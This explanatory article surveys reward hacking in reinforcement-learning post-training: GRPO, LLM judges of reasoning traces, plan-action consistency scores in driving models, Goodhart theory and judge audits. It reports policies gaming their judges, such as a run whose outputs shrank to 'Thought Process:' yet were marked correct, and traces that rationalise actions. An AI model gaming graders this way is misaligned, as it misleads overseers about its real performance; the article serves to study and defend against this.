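# Reward hacking of reasoning-quality and consistency scores in reinforcement-learning post-training

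## How reasoning and consistency came to be rewarded

Post-training is everything developers do to a large language model after pretraining it on a very large body of text. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the model is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an answer key or a test suite. But developers now also reward qualities that no answer key covers, such as whether a written chain of reasoning is good, or whether the model then acts as its reasoning said it would. These scores come from a second language model or from an automatic comparison of two parts of the output. They can rise while the reasoning and actions stay the same or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

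### Imitation first, then reward

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example outputs from people or stronger models and adjusts the model to give each token (a word or piece of a word) in those outputs a higher probability. If the model is supposed to reason before it answers, each example includes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text that comes before the answer. Researchers usually call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs.

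SFT rewards only resemblance to the examples. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a self-driving model of the same name, notes that the model may learn labelling errors, cite causes that are not in the camera image, or write an explanation that contradicts the path it then plans. Next-token prediction has no term that specifically penalises any of these failures.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead grades the policy on outputs it produced itself. Most of the work on rewarding reasoning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, and judges each output against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares outputs with one another.

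One step goes like this. Take a prompt, say a mathematics problem, and let the current policy answer it several times (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per problem; eight or sixteen is more usual). Score each answer. Then subtract the group's mean score and, in the common version, divide by the group's standard deviation:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Here r_i is the reward of output i, G is the size of the group, and A_i is the output's advantage. Verma (2026) works through an example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, in which a group of four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Within an answer, a token from the step that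 solved the problem gets the same advantage as a token of filler. To keep the policy from changing too sharply, a clip stops the update from pushing a token further once its probability has moved by more than about 20 percent, and there is usually also a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

If all the outputs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also amplifies the advantage of a rare success. In a group of eight with a single success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6, against +1 in an evenly split group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised GRPO because this division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but omits the division.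 *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) isolates this change, and *Alpamayo-R1* also omits the division.

The formula does not account for how an output earned its score. If a judge mistakes an empty phrase for an answer, and that phrase is the only one of eight outputs rewarded, it still gets the +2.6.

### Why anyone scores the reasoning

One reason is that many answers are hard to grade against an answer key. Even in mathematics, a program that compares strings using hand-written rules has trouble matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes", an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Medicine and open-ended science are much harder to grade this way. A good reply to a patient has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and no single reference string captures all of that. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aimed to extend RL to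 such questions by using a language model as the grader.

A single reward at the end of a long solution gives little information about which steps deserved credit, so *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that scores each reasoning step and gives every token the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

People also want reasons they can read, especially from a model that acts in the world, and self-driving is the clearest case. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces actions. A driving VLA takes in camera frames and the car's recent motion, then produces a short reasoning trace followed by a trajectory, the sequence of future positions it plans for the car. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* uses two front cameras and two seconds of history to plan about six seconds ahead, in points a tenth of a second apart. According to the paper, people can understand the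 written trace, a monitor could check it while the car drives, and it provides something more to reward in training.

A trajectory is a list of numbers and a trace is English, so comparing them takes something in between. Meta-actions do this job. They are short labels for manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", "steer left" or "stop", and software can read them off a trajectory moment by moment. To grade the trajectory itself, the standard measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the ones the human driver actually took:

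```
ADE = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖ planned position at t − human driver's position at t ‖
```

If a plan is off by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres at three successive points, its ADE is 0.6 metres. Lower is better, but the human's path was rarely the only safe one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in driving models, that displacement measures can penalise other safe behaviour. ADE also doesn't measure the trace, so a developer who wants the trace to be good, or to match the driving, has to add a score for that.

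### Three kinds of score

An LLM judge can compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. For example, if the reference is "180 minutes" and the policy writes "3 hours", the judge marks them as equivalent and the reward is 1. The judge can be small. *General-Reasoner* (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and used it as the reward in GRPO. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies the same idea to references written in free prose, which are hard to check with rules. This kind of judge still scores only the final answer, so the policy's reasoning may help it reach that answer but is not rewarded directly.

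A judge can also grade the reasoning trace. In *Alpamayo-R1* the judge sees a camera image, a reference trace and the policy's trace, and gives 0 to 5 points for describing the right behaviour for the right causes. Suppose the reference says that the car stops for a red light, and the policy writes that it stops for a parked van. Only the cause is wrong, so a middling score seems fair, but the judge decides exactly which. Checklists, or rubrics, are meant to narrow that discretion. Gunjal and colleagues give each question its own weighted criteria and have a judge answer yes or no on each. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. With one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3), a response that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking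 for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better in their tests.

A rule can also compare a stated plan with an action, without a judge. For example, if the trace contains a plan to yield to a pedestrian, software converts the car's trajectory into meta-actions and gives a reward of 1 if it finds "gentle decelerate" or 0 if it finds "strong accelerate". This is a consistency score, which measures agreement between parts of the policy's own output. Agreement among several answers to the same question is another. The rule doesn't check the plan against the actual road, so if the trace describes a pedestrian who isn't there and the car brakes, the policy still receives the reward. *Alpamayo-R1* combines a grade for the trace, a rule comparing plan with action, and a trajectory score in one reward.

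### What counts as reward hacking

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving that quality, or while worsening it. It doesn't require intent, because GRPO reinforces whatever scored above the group's mean, and a policy can drift into an exploit without anything resembling a plan to cheat.

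Reward hacking is different from ordinary judge error and from a weak policy. Suppose a policy gets 30 of 100 problems right and the judge accepts 33 answers, including three wrong ones. Those three are ordinary judge errors. If both figures stay the same after training, the policy is merely weak, and its low score reflects that. If they rise to 50 and 53, the policy has improved under an imperfect judge. If the number of correct answers stays at 30 but the number accepted rises to 80, the policy has learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is reward hacking.

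The usual measure of a judge's leniency is its false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty outputs of a given kind that it accepts as correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured it by submitting fixed strings with no answer in them, such as "Thought process:", on 471 mathematics problems and counting how often each judge accepted them. A high rate is a fault in the judge that exists before any training, and it may never matter if the policy never writes the string. For trained policies, the paper therefore tracks the share of evaluation outputs that match a known empty pattern, are wrong, and are still accepted by the judge. It counts exploitation only when this share is at least five percentage points above its initial level at two consecutive evaluations.

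Training runs often combine real progress with exploitation, for example with 40 answers right and 70 accepted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the two by measuring what fraction of the rubric criteria newly credited by the training judge are unanimously rejected by three stronger judges. This probably undercounts exploitation, since a wrongly credited criterion is missed if even one of the three judges accepts it. The measure also depends on the panel being right, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the panel as a stronger reference, not the truth.

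They also distinguish between a judge that misapplies its criteria and criteria that leave something out. Suppose a rubric asks for a drug's dose and its side effects. A judge that gives full credit for the dose alone has made an error. But if the rubric doesn't mention padding, a policy can add three pages of filler to both facts and still deserve full credit under the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, makes the same distinction between verifier error and specification error, and points out that a better judge fixes only verifier error.

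### Four things a good trace might be

"Good reasoning" is ambiguous, which causes serious problems once the phrase becomes a reward. A driving trace can be good in four ways: it can sound good, describe the scene accurately, agree with the action, or cause the action, in the sense that a different trace would have led to different driving. Papers draw these distinctions slightly differently. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a trace is correct about the world, whether it matches the action, and whether replacing it changes the action. Tang and colleagues distinguish a trace's grounding in the scene from the planner's reliance on it.

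*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the four diverge. A fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The next lane is clear, and the line between them is dashed, so the car may cross it.

- The trace reads: "A cyclist ahead is slowing, so I will move into the clear lane." This sounds sensible, but there is no cyclist.
- The trace reads: "A tree blocks my lane and the next lane is clear, so I will change lanes." All of it is true, but the planned trajectory runs straight on into the tree.
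- The trace is the same true one, and the trajectory does change lanes. Now someone overwrites the trace with "keep to this lane", leaves the camera images alone and runs the model again. The car changes lanes anyway. Trace and action agreed, but the plan came from the images and the text had no part in it.

A trace can also have one of these properties without having those before it. The trace describing the imaginary cyclist is false, but it could still cause the car's action. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process behind the action, so a faithful trace can be wrong about the road. Foutter and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness from usefulness, since producing a trace may improve the driving even if the trace misrepresents how the model chose its path.

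Their own check for the tree example is to edit the tree out of the picture and see whether the car then drives straight on. It is reasonable to want this from a driving model, but a model that plans from the images and ignores its own text would also pass. Overwriting the trace while holding the images fixed tests more directly whether the words matter. Of the three driving models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, ORION had the traces that agreed best with its driving, yet the meaning of those traces did not affect how it drove. For driving VLAs in general, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) still calls it an open question whether the stated rationales reflect causal reasoning or only fluent description.

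A judge that sees the camera image can reward a trace for sounding right and, if it interprets the image accurately enough, for being true. A rule can reward agreement between the trace and the driving action. Neither measures whether the trace influences the action, because testing that requires changing the trace and running the model again. Foutter and colleagues consider this influence generally impractical to optimise directly, so they also train on consistency, which a policy can achieve whether or not it uses its trace.

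## Theory: why agreement and approval are weak targets

A policy that earns a consistency reward without using its trace is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. There are strong theoretical reasons to expect a judge's approval and a policy's agreement with itself to fail in this way, but theory is much less useful for predicting when they will.

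### How a measure and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose an LLM judge's score for a trace is the trace's true quality plus random error. The top-scoring traces are then partly the best and partly the luckiest, so on average they are worse than their scores suggest. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the loss. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, then

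```
expected quality at score s = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))
```

If a score's error varies as much as the quality it measures, an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Half of the apparent gain is error, but expected quality still rises with the score. This kind of noise makes optimization less efficient, but it doesn't make the policy worse.

Extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, can make it worse. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers were always better in a judge's training data, the judge may keep preferring length well past the point where more text helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap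 between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. A yes-or-no reward has no tail in their strict sense, but the result suggests that a judge with rare, enormous errors is more dangerous than one that is often slightly off.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what it used to reflect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher alters students' grades to raise them, though the students have learned nothing more. Consistency scores seem especially exposed to this problem. A policy that understands a traffic scene tends to write the right plan and carry it out, so agreement between plan and action is a sign of understanding. But training can produce that agreement directly, without improving the policy's understanding.

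In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals exploits the measure. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it. That warning matters more for the far stronger models of 2026. The other three mechanisms don't require a policy to have goals of its own.

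### When a proxy cannot be hacked

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but still safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

```
J_true(π) > J_true(π′)   and   J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)
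```

J is the total reward a policy earns on average. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so it is hackable.

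The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model can vary its probabilities continuously, and for policies like that almost no proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies with "volume", meaning one that contains small adjustments in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward don't increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set has volume too.

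Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in that theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The paper also extends the impossibility result to mistakes about how the world works, so a developer with a perfect reward but an imperfect simulator has much the same problem.

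I would not read too much into the impossibility result. It assumes a finite decision problem and a policy that can change in any direction, but a neural network's parameters may not allow every change. More importantly, it concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists and doesn't show whether training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, in which a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the policy worse than that base.

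A reward that depends only on text gives the same score to two policies that write the same words but behave differently. *The Compliance Gap*, a 2026 paper, considers such a reward when the user cares only about what the system does. It concludes that training leaves a policy promising more than it delivers on average, although this result depends heavily on the theorem's assumption that training favours helpful-sounding text. A consistency score avoids this particular problem because it is based on the action as well as the text.

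### Over-optimisation curves, then and now

Gao and colleagues measured how output quality changes during optimisation. Human grading at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model. The optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

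The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curves, they measured how far the policy's distribution over outputs had moved from its starting point, using a quantity called KL divergence, and took its square root, d:

```
best-of-n:               R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)
```

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast that improvement declines. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and falls to zero by d ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues link α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up longer. A penalty for drifting from the starting model acted only like early stopping and did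 not improve the gold score at a given distance.

The formula has held up fairly well as a description. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats the curves as proof of Goodhart's law. That is too strong, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several and keeping the one that fit best.

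Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a derivation for the early rise. They model optimisation as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean, and picking it costs a KL divergence of roughly log N, so quality grows with the square root of the divergence. But M comparisons can carry information about at most 2M responses, which limits how many draws anyone can usefully choose among:

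```
gain ≲ σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(p·M)) )
```

K is the allowed divergence, σ is the spread of true quality, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log(p·M), further optimisation no longer improves true quality. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak quality, though a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy. M also has no obvious counterpart when the judge is an off-the-shelf model with a prompt, as many judges of reasoning are.

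Gao and colleagues (2022) had weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation, but more recent work is harder to reconcile with this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing and then used them to train policies. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested, yet judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the direct-answer judge's policy peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold evaluator was itself a direct-answer model, which may have biased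 it towards policies trained with direct-answer judges. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. I think the results still support a narrower conclusion, that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to show that it will make a good reward.

The initial rise may also be absent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, against frozen judges that saw no reference answer. Under a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge gained more than four percentage points in average accuracy at any point in training. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly as a control, the larger policy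 gained about five points, so training against the judges caused its flat accuracy. The smaller policy showed no clear gain in the control either, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

### A score that never looks at the road

All of this applies to any proxy, but a score for agreement between plan and action has a further weakness. The policy produces both the plan and the action, so it can raise the score by changing either one to match the other, whereas an answer key stays fixed whatever the policy does.

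In a hypothetical set of 100 driving scenes, 60 call for steady driving and 40 for braking. In each scene, the policy writes one of two plans, "keep lane, maintain speed" or "brake", and then takes one of those two actions. Before training, the plan and action agree in 62 scenes, with both right in 56 and both wrong in 6. In the other 38, only the plan is right in 24 and only the action is right in 14. The plan is therefore right in 80 scenes and the action in 70.

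At this stage agreement is a very good sign. When plan and action agree, the action is right 90 percent of the time (56 of 62), and when they disagree, only 37 percent (14 of 38). A developer who looked at these figures might reasonably decide to reward agreement. But there are several ways to reach 100:

| | Plan and action agree | Plan right | Action right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62 | 80 | 70 |
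| The action comes to follow the words | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| The words come to describe an action already settled | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Both collapse to "keep lane, maintain speed" | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The developer wanted the action to change to match the words, which does improve the driving. If the words change to match the action instead, the car drives as before and the plans get worse, since the policy now writes a rationalisation of what it was already going to do. If both collapse, the car drives on through all 40 scenes where it should have braked. The score is 100 in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish these outcomes. The collapsed policy also scores higher than the original on the proxy (100 to 62) but lower on driving (60 to 70), which is the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, only the collapse would count as hacking,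 because rationalisation doesn't make the driving worse.

Nor does the reward push towards the truth. In a single scene, let p be the probability that the policy writes "keep lane, maintain speed" and q the probability that it drives that way, and suppose for simplicity that the two vary independently. The expected score is

```
p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)
```

and its slope with respect to p is 2q − 1. If the policy already leans towards driving steadily (q above one half), writing the steady plan more often pays, and the same holds with p and q exchanged. A policy that leans towards steady driving in both words and action gets pushed further that way, even in a scene with a pedestrian in the road. Training thus amplifies whatever the policy already tends to do. Since 60 of the 100 scenes call for steady driving, a policy that generalises across scenes could easily carry that habit into the other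 40. Rewards for matching the majority of a policy's own answers can collapse in a similar way.

Vague wording is a fourth way to reach full agreement. "Proceed as conditions require" fits braking and steady driving equally well. If the checker accepts it, the score is 100, but the action is still right in only 70 scenes and the plan no longer makes any claim that could be right or wrong. A rule that gives credit only for a recognisable manoeuvre can reject this wording, but a lenient LLM judge might accept it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result in legal reasoning, where the trained policy became wordier, heavier on citations and "perpetually non-committal". On 84 held-out examples, its score approached 0.99 although almost all its answers were wrong. That score was already slightly higher for wrong answers before training, and the task involved no driving action, so the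 case shows that vague answers can score well, but not that consistency rewards cause vagueness.

Developers usually add a reward that does depend on the road, such as closeness to the human driver's path. This helps, but how much depends on its weight. Suppose each scene earns 1 for agreement and w for a right action. Per 100 scenes, the original policy earns 62 + 70w and the collapsed one earns 100 + 60w, so the collapsed policy scores higher whenever w is below 3.8. And whatever the value of w, a policy that acts on its words scores the same as one that drives equally well and writes its explanation to match its action.

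### What a perfect checker could establish

Foutter and colleagues try to say precisely what consistency can reveal about faithfulness. They split the trace into a scene description, a justification and a meta-action, and treat driving as a chain:

```
image → scene description → justification → meta-action → trajectory
```

They define a faithful policy as one in which each step depends only on the step before. If someone overwrites the meta-action "keep lane" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, because the image cannot influence it directly and restore the original plan. They then check five pairs: the four neighbouring pairs in the chain, plus the justification against the trajectory. A trace passes only if all five are consistent. One pair compares the scene description with the image, so the check takes the road into account, which a simple comparison of plan and action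 does not.

The proposition is that a faithful policy always passes a perfect checker. The proof sketch is that each step comes from the one before it, so a perfect checker finds adjacent steps consistent. The trajectory depends on the justification only through the meta-action between them, so the trajectory's contents must trace back to the justification, and that pair passes too.

Consistency is necessary for faithfulness in this sense, but not sufficient. The car that would have changed lanes around the fallen tree regardless of what was in its trace could pass all five checks.

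The assumption that each step depends only on the one before is very strong, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Under this assumption, the planner would receive only the words "turn left", without any information about where the junction is or how sharply the road bends. In a usable driving model, the trajectory must also depend on the image, as it does in the policy they start from. The proposition therefore describes an ideal that practical models will not meet exactly.

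I also think the "necessary" half holds only if every step makes sense given the one before, which the proof sketch assumes. A policy that accelerates whenever its trace says "brake" fails the check, even though the trace completely controls the car. So a failed check shows that something is wrong, but not that the trace had no influence.

No perfect checker exists. Foutter and colleagues use a trained critic instead, which raised measured consistency in their experiments. But a policy can learn to exploit a critic's errors, just as it can with any other judge.

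### Which flaw, and how soon

Theory doesn't predict which of these failures a given training run will produce. The Goodhart taxonomy doesn't rank its mechanisms by likelihood, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about the path training takes.

Whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw must depend partly on what it already writes, because GRPO can reinforce only outputs that it samples. Suppose a judge accepts some empty phrase, and each training step draws 64 outputs. If the policy writes the phrase once in 100 outputs, the phrase will appear in nearly half of all steps. If the policy writes it once in 10,000 outputs, it will take about 156 steps on average to first appear, and a short run might never sample it. This calculation requires knowing the flaw beforehand, and developers generally don't.

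Wang's experiments tested whether the speed of exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the judge alone. In one comparison chosen in advance, if the gap explanation were right, the policy in the pairing with the wider gap should have taken at least as long to get halfway to fooling its judge completely. Instead, it got there about 3.5 times sooner, near step 26 rather than step 90. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training also tended to be fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally.

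Wang then tried to predict the outcome for three new judges from measurements taken before training. The predictor chosen beforehand ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly. The simpler measure of how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones ordered all three pairs correctly, but a random ordering would do so one time in six. Judge size didn't reliably predict the outcome either. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different model families, lost about 37, 67 and 85 percent of their initial ability to reject wrong answers from the same small policy.

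## Audits of LLM judges: what they accept without a correct answer

A developer can audit a judge before training anything by giving it a fixed set of outputs of known quality and counting its mistakes. In several audits, judges accepted text that contained no answer at all. In others, they favoured wrong answers that were long, well presented or full of invented citations.

### Empty phrases that pass as answers

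*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that revealed the best-known of these flaws. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replied YES or NO. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94 percent of the trained policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3 percent only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of the responses correct, even though it had the reference answers.

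Zhao and colleagues then tested for the flaw without any training. They submitted each of ten empty responses as the answer to about 18,000 questions. The responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three mathematical benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and AIME, from easiest to hardest) and two general reasoning benchmarks. The standard prompt included an instruction to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive.

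| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst single result | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |

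These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. The variation within each judge across phrases or benchmarks is more likely to carry over. General-Verifier, the small judge from *General-Reasoner*, accepted "Thought process:" on 87 percent of AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on one of the general benchmarks but accepted it on 58 percent of MATH problems. An audit that tried only one phrase on one benchmark could easily have found no problem with either judge.

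Larger judges did not always accept fewer empty responses. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest, but its agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was barely better than chance. False positives rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

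If that explanation is right, hiding the question from the judge should reduce false positives. Doing so cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 88 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 79 to 3 percent on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning, one of the general benchmarks, the rate only fell from 62 to 50 percent, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Answers to many general questions are also hard to grade without seeing the question.

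Having the judge reason before each of five verdicts and taking the majority lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-acceptance rate from 67 to 51 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13 to 40 percent. Banning the known phrases wouldn't be enough either. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones similar to their English phrases, and on half of the GSM8K problems GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step."

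### Training a judge to reject them

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on empty openers labelled as wrong. They started with 160,000 examples from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it NO. These sentences usually introduce the solution without solving any of the problem. None of the ten test phrases appeared among them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples, and call the two resulting judges Master-RM.

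On the ten phrases, the smaller Master-RM had an average false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a maximum of 2.9 percent. The larger one averaged 0.8 percent, with a maximum of 5.4 percent. Neither had become noticeably worse at ordinary grading. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that compare answers with references, the smaller model scored 94.5 percent and the larger 95.2 percent, compared with 94.2 percent for GPT-4o.

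The 20,000 added examples account for only part of this improvement. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* had trained a judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model on just the original 160,000 examples. That judge averaged 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the untuned model, though the two used different prompts. The added examples made more difference to the worst result, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

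Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against Master-RM, a gap that *Checking the Checkers* also points out. They tested only symbols and openings, and they suggest that future work look at phrases that tend to come late in a solution, such as a claim to have verified the result.

### Wrong answers that look right

A policy that writes full solutions may never give just a colon as its answer, but it can easily become wordier or more confident. Auditors test whether a judge would reward this by changing an answer's presentation without changing its correctness.

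Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models as judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Each judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one that had some superficial advantage. There were 500 pairs for each kind of advantage, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording, with the right answer hedged | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
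| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Invented citations and institutions | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer. Confident tone and tidy formatting, two common concerns about LLM judges, had little effect on these models, while invented authority had much more. The tone and authority pairs came from the same set of questions, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

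Claude's score as a judge rose from 78.8 to 90.6 percent when it was warned about fake authority before deciding, but only to 84.4 percent when it critiqued its own verdict afterwards. In a typical failure, the critique correctly labelled the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labelled the original verdict as unbiased.

There is less evidence that judges penalise hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples from simulated job interviews, including one in which Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a sensible but tentative answer about taking feedback from teammates. The judge's explanation was that the answer lacked detail, which may have been fair, since it was only one sentence long.

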